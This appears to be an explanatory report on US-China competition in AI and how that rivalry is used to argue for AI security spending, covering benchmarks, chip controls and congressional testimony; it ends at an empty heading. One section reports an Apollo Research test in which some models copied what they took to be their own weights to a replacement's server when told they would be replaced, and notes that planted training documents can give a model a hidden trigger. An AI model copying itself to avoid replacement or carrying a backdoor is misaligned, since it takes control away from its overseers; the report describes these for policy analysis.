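# US-China competition over AI and the security of AI systems

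## What are the United States and China competing over in AI, and what counts as AI security?

The United States and China produce most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Companies in the two countries compete to train better models, obtain chips, hire researchers and win users. Their governments compete through subsidies, trade restrictions and national plans. In Washington, the rivalry has become a leading reason for spending on "AI security", a phrase that officials, companies and researchers use for three different kinds of protection.

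### Models, weights and agents

The models at issue are very large collections of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text, code or images well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. M4, which the Chinese developer MiniMax released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The model uses about 66 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

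Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and usually pay by the token. The developer can log those requests, refuse some or close an account. Many Chinese developers have instead published open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them or see what people do with them.

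The division between closed American and open Chinese models is less clear than it was. *MiniMax-M4*, a profile by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the Chinese model M4 as proprietary. As of late October, Beijing-based Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights of its strongest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. It might open files, run a program, process the error message and try again. Agents make security more important because they can break into software using the same process they use to repair it.

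### What the two countries compete over

Models are the most visible part of the contest. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of serious firms in China. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models).

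Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best of them. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China in October 2022 and again in 2023. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described the effects to a House committee in April. Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 percent of that market, and Huawei sold about half of those. Manufacturing is the main constraint on China's chip industry. Its factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, so they produce their best chips on older equipment, with more waste and at higher cost.

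American companies' larger budgets widen the gap in computing power. According to Chan, Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned, as of April, to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage by using American chips in data centres outside China. The US Commerce Department targeted this practice with a licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. If Moonshot loses access to American chips abroad entirely, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

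The supply of researchers is more evenly spread. By Chan's account, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many people trained in China work in American laboratories. Andrew Lohn, who leads a Georgetown University team that studies AI and cybersecurity, told a congressional commission that Beijing has used both inducements and coercion to bring experts to China, and that American policy has helped it by driving foreign talent away (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index credits the United States with 50 notable models and China with 30, and attributes 41 percent of the top papers to China, according to a machine-written digest that Caixin Global (2026) published.

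Adoption means getting people and businesses to use one's models, and Chinese developers have done very well at it. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where programmers download models. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many competing models, carried about 85 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in the thirty days to early October. That made it the most-used model on the platform, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily.

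Chinese models are no longer clearly cheaper than American ones, although low cost is the usual explanation for their use. MiniMax M4 costs about $1.74 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, and in October OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher on comparable work for $1.27. Open weights also let customers run a model without sending data to anyone, which is why some large American companies use them too.

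The two countries also compete over military and intelligence uses of AI. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for defence and attack. He said the two proper aims of export controls were to keep American technology out of the Chinese armed forces and to preserve an American edge in frontier models. Lohn raised the more immediate concern that the leading models have begun to give their holders a tactical advantage, above all in finding and exploiting software flaws.

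### What Beijing wants from AI

In its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. A second programme, "AI Plus", followed in August 2025 and is mostly about using AI in manufacturing, science, health care, education and government. The State Council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

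Chan takes these plans as evidence that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He argues that they want a general-purpose technology that raises productivity across many sectors, and that they are competing in several areas at once: efficient models, wide adoption, and robots and other machines that put AI into the physical world. This "embodied AI" is a major priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Lohn offered a similar view two weeks later. He told the commission that American firms race to build the most capable system whatever it costs, hoping it will improve itself and give them a runaway advantage, while Chinese firms try to reach as many users as possible with models that are good enough and cheap.

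This reading calls for caution for two reasons. First, Chan attributes the Chinese emphasis partly to scarcity, since developers without enough chips or capital have little choice but to work on efficiency, and the emphasis may fade if the shortage ends. Second, the description fits the government better than the companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and MiniMax's head of developer relations said in December that the company had found a way to scale up its training further and would keep closing the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, IT之家 reported.

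The importance of the American lead in frontier AI depends largely on how the technology will develop, which is disputed. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive one. If it spreads slowly through factories and offices, as electricity did, the country that uses it most widely may gain more than the one with the best model.

### From the 2021 commission to Kimi K3

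The current American argument for competing with China in AI predates today's chatbots. In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In March 2021, the commissioners concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and they named China as the rival with the talent and ambition to overtake it.

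Few Americans outside the field saw a Chinese model as a serious competitor until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before it answers. American technology shares then lost about $1 trillion in value. Business Today (2026) reported that, according to the Stanford index, R1 briefly matched the best American system in February. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan gave the job of evaluating American and Chinese frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

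Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 immediately joined the top tier of models, and it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Within a week, CAISI and its British counterpart had published test results suggesting that China had not caught up.

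### How large the American lead is

American models still lead overall at the end of 2026. This year's estimates of the lead range from two to eight months, or from 3 percent to more than 20 percent, and much of the spread comes from the choice of measure.

The independent index from Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score out of 100. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Among all models with downloadable weights, the best scored 32. In early December, China's MiniMax M4 scored 47, matching Kimi's slightly revised score. Both were 11 points below the October leader. The current gap is at least that large, because American developers have since released newer models.

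Before that October revision, Artificial Analysis's index had shown a gap of 3 points. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the index. Developers can deliberately tune a model for a public test, or the questions can leak into its training data, and private questions make both much less likely. The private tests may not explain the whole change, because Artificial Analysis also dropped three older tests and added harder ones. Still, the gap quadrupled, which is a strong reason to doubt rankings based mostly on public tests.

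The same doubt applies to gaps given as percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, China Daily reported on 9 October. Less than three weeks later, a version of that model scored 32 on the revised index against the leader's 58, or 45 percent lower. Stanford's index had put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March and described the gap as "effectively closed". These percentages depend heavily on the scale, since two models of very different ability can both score above 90 on an easy test.

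One attempt to get around this is to estimate how many months ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed up to then (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI uses a method similar to one from educational testing to place models on a single scale of ability, based on their results on many tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If one model has even odds of solving a task, or a 50 percent chance, a model 400 points below it has odds of one to ten, or about a 9 percent chance.

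Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It also found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones, regardless of country, by an average of four months since January 2026. Commentators often treat the two gaps as the same. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind, and at least four.

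Even when analysts agree on models' scores, they can reach different estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a Chinese model seldom matches an earlier American model's score exactly. Suppose the best American model scored 50 in January, its successor scored 56 in April, and a Chinese model reaches 53 in September. The lag is eight months if counted from the American model just below and five if counted from the one just above. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives six and a half months.

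No single number could be right in any case, because the lead differs so much from one ability to another. The October results from Artificial Analysis show how much:

| Test | Best American score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a computer's command line) | below 67% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
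| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | 45% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | 34% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| HLE-Diamond (difficult reasoning and knowledge questions) | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 37% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

A Chinese model came first on one test but reached little more than half the American score on two others. Mowshowitz offered a partial explanation when K3 came out. He judged it closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage when developers train a model on particular kinds of task, than in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its breadth. That would fit a strong result at the command line and a weak one on expert knowledge. It fits the science tasks less well, because those are also done at a command line. But they were new to the index in October, and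 MiniMax M4 scored 43 percent on them five weeks later, so some of that gap may reflect how recently developers started working on the skill.

The most telling difference for national security is in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests from July. In one, a model had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In the other test, a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. However, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their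 full ability, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. The results are preliminary, and Moonshot has since produced a stronger model.

All of these figures describe how capable Chinese models are, regardless of how they became so. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates homegrown ability, which comes from Chinese chips, talent and data, from ability derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Better protection of American models would widen the American lead if Chinese developers depend heavily on those models, but would change little otherwise. There is some evidence of dependence. According to one of the unnamed people in The Business Times' account, Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with its next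 flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. Chan thinks there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and he points to the original methods that Chinese laboratories have published. Chinese models may combine homegrown and derived ability, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the proportions.

### Three meanings of AI security

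In its narrow sense, AI security means protecting AI systems themselves from theft, tampering and misuse. A thief who copied the weights of a closed frontier model could run it without the owner's knowledge and remove its safeguards. Lohn told the commission that American researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents planted in a model's training data can give it a hidden trigger, so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears.

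Politicians often use the same words for protecting people and networks from adversaries who use AI. Lohn's example was a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models in a series of intrusions against real victims, patiently trying many approaches with ordinary hacking tools. The victims of such attacks may not own or use any AI. They need the same defenses as before, such as prompt software updates and well-configured networks, but they need them sooner.

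The third meaning, which many researchers call AI safety or control, is protection against AI systems that escape the control of the people who run them. Apollo Research, a testing organisation in London, tested for this behaviour in December 2024. It gave models a goal to pursue and left a memo in their files saying that a different model would soon replace them. Some models copied what the files labelled as their own weights onto the replacement's server. The server and the weights were fake, so no model escaped. The test involved no foreign adversary, and it showed that the behaviour was possible under contrived conditions.

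Money spent on one of these problems may do nothing for the others. Securing the weights of American models does not stop an attacker who has downloaded a capable open-weight model, and defending a hospital network does not prevent someone from stealing weights from an American laboratory. Some measures address more than one problem. Strict limits on who and what can copy a model's weights help against both a spy and a model that tries to copy itself. Rivalry with China is a direct reason to guard against theft and intrusion, but the danger of losing control of a model would exist even if only one country were building them.

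## How is rivalry with China used to argue for spending on AI security?

American officials, lawmakers and companies regularly cite China when they ask for money or new rules for AI, but they seldom give the whole argument. One witness tells Congress how small the American lead has become, another describes a theft, and another asks for a larger budget. The full argument has five premises:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
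2. The Chinese government, or people working for it, would use powerful AI against Americans.
3. American AI systems and computer networks are exposed to theft, tampering and intrusion.
4. Public spending would reduce that exposure.
5. Private firms will not pay for enough protection on their own.

Speakers conclude from these premises that the government should spend more on AI security. The premises concern ability, intentions, defences and money, so strong evidence for one may not support the others. For example, a spy's conviction establishes that a theft took place, but not whether a bigger security budget would have prevented it.

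### China is close behind

To support this premise, a speaker needs test results that compare the two countries' models at the same date, and a reason to think a lead of that size matters. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, gave Congress a mild version of it in January 2026. In *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) wrote that America had a "comfortable lead" in 2020, but "by 2024 the gap had begun to close significantly". His written statement refers to "our closest competitors" and never names China.

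The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, had used stronger words in 2024. Its members called the two countries "neck and neck" in critical and emerging technologies in general, but put the United States ahead in AI models, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

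By 2026, speakers were measuring the US lead over China in AI in months. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, estimated it at about seven months in testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Mahmood (2026), *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said it was six to nine months, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

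In November, Moolenaar's committee published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The two chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", particularly cybersecurity. Their example was the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai). In September, an American developer had found that the model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That example puts the lag in hacking at about five months, only slightly less than six. The difference in access is more important, because Anthropic chose who got Mythos Preview, while anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the chairmen's estimate, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

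People who make this argument usually rely on rhetoric to explain why a few months should matter so much. Moolenaar told his committee in April that "we cannot afford a future where Beijing dominates this technology". At the same hearing Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, said the country with the best models and infrastructure "will likely win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". Both quotations come from *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026). Alperovitch may be right, but he is forecasting how AI will develop, and test scores cannot confirm his forecast.

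Speakers who want better protection also need to show that China is close behind because of copying. Chhabra said that the United States could have been 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese firms had not distilled American models. Mahmood argued that the steady lag points to copying, since Chinese developers would be unlikely to stay a constant few months behind if they were inventing independently. But the lag would also be steady if Chinese developers read the same papers, learned from each American release what was possible, and then needed a few extra months because they had fewer chips. Mahmood conceded in the same testimony that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Chhabra's estimate is more specific, but he is an executive at a company that competes with the firms he accused.

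### China would use AI against Americans

Supporting this premise requires evidence of actual operations linked to the Chinese state, or of plans for them, because a capable Chinese weapon or model shows only what Beijing could do.

Much of the case made in Congress consists of lists of threats and striking images. At Kratsios's January hearing, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, spoke of threats ranging from "research espionage and AI-enabled cyberattacks to the collection of Americans' sensitive data" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Democrats make the case too. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois showed the select committee a video of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and said, "Imagine if it was firing at an American soldier" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The video was evidence that the weapon existed, but its use against an American soldier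 was hypothetical.

Mahmood was more concrete, telling the committee that Iran had just used "weapons systems powered by Chinese AI technology" to attack American forces. Later in his testimony, apparently referring to the same matter, he said Iran was "reportedly" using Chinese satellite intelligence to find targets. The sale of such intelligence would be serious, but it is different from an AI-powered weapon, and a link to the Chinese government would need separate evidence.

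The joint committee report has a similar gap. It describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are good evidence that criminals or spies can put Chinese models to harmful use. But anyone can download those models, so the choice of tool is weak evidence of who sent the attacker.

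David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, saw government power itself as the danger. In Feith (2026), *AI and the American Dream*, he told a Senate committee that AI lets a state combine voice recordings, purchases, medical records and locations to track or coerce particular people, on a scale that twentieth-century tyrants could not achieve. He feared that Beijing would build such systems and export them.

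Andrew Lohn, the Georgetown researcher, was the most cautious witness. He had just described a Chinese intrusion campaign that used Anthropic's models, and he saw "real concern" that AI could substantially increase China's ability to break into networks. But he judged in April that the risk was so far "more hypothetical than realized". That is a weaker premise than most politicians use, though it may be enough to justify spending on AI security, because governments routinely prepare for attacks before they suffer them.

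### American systems are exposed

Evidence that AI developers are vulnerable to theft can come from court cases, reports of break-ins, or tests in which authorized hackers try to steal a model. The court evidence is strong but limited. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of the company's AI secrets in 2022 and 2023 to benefit China.

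The evidence that states have stolen model weights is much weaker. Mahmood told Congress that "insiders believe" states regularly steal the weights of frontier models, citing interviews by Gladstone AI, a consulting firm. He also repeated a joke from one developer's staff that their employer was really the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on all of its work. These suspicions justify an investigation but don't prove theft. Mahmood wants the National Security Agency (NSA), which has skilled hackers, to run practice attacks on developers that volunteer, and this would help to settle the matter.

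Lohn gave a plausible reason to expect AI developers to have weak defences. Many are young companies with little experience of professional spies, and their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. According to Lohn, most past major intrusions into ordinary networks involved lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data. These lapses are cheap to fix, and most have nothing to do with AI.

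### Public money would help, and firms will not pay for enough

Witnesses tend to show that an agency is small and busy, rather than how much theft or damage a given budget would prevent. Mahmood suggested $50–100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre, which had received $30 million in total since 2023. It had 20 to 30 full-time staff and at least 21 assignments from two government documents alone. Those numbers are a fair argument that CAISI cannot do everything the White House has asked of it, but Congress cannot use them to estimate how many thefts a centre several times as large would stop.

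Lohn tried to compare cost with benefit for chip smuggling. He said stopping even a small fraction of the billions of dollars in illegal shipments would justify more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. In the $2.5 billion smuggling case prosecutors announced in March, for example, one percent would be $25 million worth of chips. That sum is only a rough guide to the benefit, because a chip's price doesn't measure the harm it could do in Chinese hands.

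The premise about private firms rests on what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer that loses its weights may lose customers, but it does not pay for the damage if a foreign military uses the model to break into power companies. It will therefore buy less security than the country would want. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a companion paper to Mahmood's testimony, says that developers have "little incentive to invest in security".

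The claim that developers spend "little" on security is too strong. Mahmood himself quoted Anthropic's security chief as saying that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file that holds the weights. Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing accounts that help distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". Developers lose sales when their models are copied, so they have a strong incentive to prevent it. The argument could still rest on a more modest premise, that firms spend a good deal on security but less than it takes to stop a state's best hackers. Showing this would require comparing developers' security budgets with the cost of defences at that level.

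Even then, it would not follow that taxpayers should pay, because the government could make the companies pay. The premises support action on AI security better than they support public spending on it. Lohn favoured mandatory security measures for large developers and pointed to California's AI law SB-53, which uses annual revenue of $500 million as one of its thresholds. A company of that size can afford security. Federal officials under both Biden and Trump have already imposed cybersecurity rules on pipelines and railways. Much of Mahmood's programme, including whistleblower protection and minimum security standards, also costs the public little.

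### Spending to go faster

Some speakers start from the same rivalry and ask for money or policies that would speed up American AI. The best-known example is the first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts a programme's orders ahead of others.

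Neither step would make a model harder to steal. That omission is odd given the comparison to the Manhattan Project, because Soviet spies inside that project passed bomb designs to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

The Trump administration's version of the argument relies less on a single programme. Kratsios told Congress in January that the priorities were to remove barriers to innovation, secure energy and export American technology. "If we act decisively, the American AI stack can become the dominant stack worldwide", he said, according to The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*. The "stack" is everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. Babin wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* (July 2026) that the race with China depended on good policy, not government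 control. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back cheap American models to counter Chinese ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

Companies helped supply the language for this argument. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the government's new AI plan could ensure that democratic AI prevailed over authoritarian AI.

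The premises that AI systems are exposed and that firms underinvest in their security barely support the conclusion that America should move faster. Supporters of that conclusion have to assume instead that China will fall further behind if America speeds up, and they seldom defend this assumption.

### Spending to protect

Mahmood, Feith and Lohn drew the other conclusion, but each wanted to protect something different. Mahmood focused on the laboratories. He asked for a task force against distillation, NSA exercises, and a law letting the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) set minimum security standards for every large developer. A 2025 law already required the department to write such standards, but it set no deadline and covered only military contractors.

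Feith mainly wanted to keep China from getting computing power, and AI security in the narrow sense was a small part of his programme. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He thought this American advantage would last only if Washington enforced its export controls. He supported a package of Senate bills on chip sales, smuggling, chipmaking machines, distillation, and the rental of American chips over the internet.

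The companies also make this appeal. In a February 2026 memo to Moolenaar's committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI also asked the government to help the industry agree on defences against distillation. Anthropic has written that "no company can solve this alone", and it wants tighter export controls.

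The commission has moved in the same direction, with two proposals much more limited than a Manhattan Project. In November 2026 its members recommended independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, as Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reported. They also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

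### Where the two conclusions conflict

Many politicians want both speed and protection. The joint committee report has one set of recommendations headed "Build the American Alternative" and another headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". Feith also wanted faster innovation at home and more exports to friendly countries, as well as controls to stop China from catching up. The two aims are partly compatible, but they conflict in at least four ways.

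Copying is the most basic problem. Suppose that China, by distillation or theft, matches each American advance seven months later. If extra money brings an American model forward from December to June, the Chinese version arrives in January instead of the following July. The lead is still seven months, but China gets any dangerous ability six months sooner. Lohn concluded that because Americans are giving AI companies energy, water, financing and relief from regulation, Congress should demand proof that developers can protect their technology "as a precondition to receiving our support".

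Openness creates a second conflict. According to the joint report, the United States lacks an open-weight model that matches China's on price and performance. If an American developer released one, Chinese developers could download it like anyone else. A government that pays for such a model may win customers from Chinese firms, but it cannot keep the weights secret.

Exports are an even harder issue. Kratsios wanted American technology to dominate world markets. Feith agreed on exports to allies but warned that Chinese firms had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and rented others in data centres outside China. He also rejected the idea that success means a large share of the Chinese market, because chips sold there help Chinese companies train better models and compete elsewhere.

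Mahmood cited an estimate that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China, and he treated them as a security risk because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. Lohn wanted more visas and a warmer welcome for foreign researchers, so that their skills would benefit America and not China. Both have a point, because Ding did steal Google's secrets, but one conviction is poor grounds for suspecting thousands of people, and a laboratory that drove them away would make slower progress. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June hearing on Chinese espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

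### Does talk of a race describe China, or provoke it?

The oldest objection is to the word "race". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is racing yet. If each government believes the other is rushing towards a decisive advantage, each has a reason to rush, cut corners on safety and treat cooperation as weakness. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American claims about a Chinese race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence.

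The commission's 2024 recommendation is a good example. "China is racing towards AGI", commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024). Critics soon pointed out that the commission's nearly 800-page report mentioned AGI only a few times and offered no evidence for his claim. They compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. Lohn's view that China is running a different race also counts against Helberg's claim.

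Supporters of a tougher policy have two good replies. First, China has its own reasons to compete. Feith argued that its drive for self-reliance long predates the chip controls. In 2017, well before the commission mentioned a Manhattan Project, China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Second, China's spies could want American models even if China is not racing to AGI. Better laboratory security does not threaten China, so the objection applies mainly to spending meant to speed up AI development. It has some force against export controls, which are meant to hold China back, but very little against laboratory security.

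There are small signs of the mutual suspicion that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. The American side often uses the language of war or comic books. The think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) gave a House committee testimony titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that American officials cast their country as a "superhero" and China as a "supervillain".

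In July 2026 a delegation from the commission visited China for the first time in seven years, and its leader complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. The analyst Denis Simon said that Beijing sees the commission as a player in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, so letting technology executives speak frankly to its members would bring risk for little gain. The nationalist Chinese news site 观察者网 reported his remarks in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), which calls the commission hawkish and dismisses its latest warnings as hype. If Simon is right, hostile language deprives Americans of chances to find out what China is trying to do.

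Some politicians want to compete with China and talk to it at the same time. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called in November for "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI. He said the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water systems any more than Americans want them hacking theirs (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

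### Who benefits from the argument?

Another objection is that the people and companies who make this argument most loudly stand to gain from it. When Helberg spoke to Reuters, he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. The commission's plan would have given long-term contracts to AI and data centre companies. OpenAI and Anthropic lose business to cheap Chinese models, and the controls that Anthropic supports would slow their Chinese competitors.

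The companies have an interest in being believed, but court records and government tests have both confirmed parts of what they say. Their business interests also differ. A chip company gains from sales to China that Anthropic would like to stop, and it can defend those sales as a way of keeping China dependent on American technology. Claims that only the companies can verify, such as Chhabra's estimate of what distillation has cost America, deserve less weight.

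A related suspicion is that people who mainly worry about AI escaping human control may talk about China because it is more persuasive in Washington than talk of rogue machines. Their motives are hard to prove, but proposals justified by competition with China do overlap with those of the AI safety community. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Mahmood's case for funding it is almost entirely about China, yet he draws on research into hidden behaviour in models and asks for whistleblower protections, both long-standing concerns of the AI safety community. He also praises *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that warns about both superintelligence and Chinese spies.

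Supporting a measure for two reasons is not dishonest, but safety advocates take a risk because they do not control what listeners conclude. A legislator who accepts that China is close behind may vote for better security, or may decide that safety testing would delay America too much.

### Does the argument persuade?

The China argument clearly wins agreement on the goal. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that, at Feith's hearing in June, senators of both parties supported keeping the American lead. Feith described work on the export-control bills as "notably bipartisan".

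Republicans and Democrats agree much less often about money. At Kratsios's January hearing, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, protested that the administration's 2026 budget cut $325 million from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. When Kratsios returned in July, Republicans repeatedly invoked China in support of his science plans, but the committee split sharply along party lines over funding, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Fear of China does not seem to lead reliably to public funding, since CAISI, a small testing office with a China mission, should have been among the easiest things to fund.

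None of this shows whether the argument changes minds, because legislators who were already worried about China may be using it to explain their votes. A proper test would describe the same security programme to two randomly chosen groups, mention China to only one, and compare their support. Ordinary polls can't make that comparison, but they suggest that speed is not most voters' priority. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent put speed first.

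## How much public money has followed the argument?

The federal government openly sets aside tens of millions of dollars a year for securing AI models. Export controls get hundreds of millions. Both sums are easy to overstate because news reports often call requests, authorisations and appropriations all "funding", when only an appropriation gives an agency money to spend.

### Requests, authorisations and appropriations

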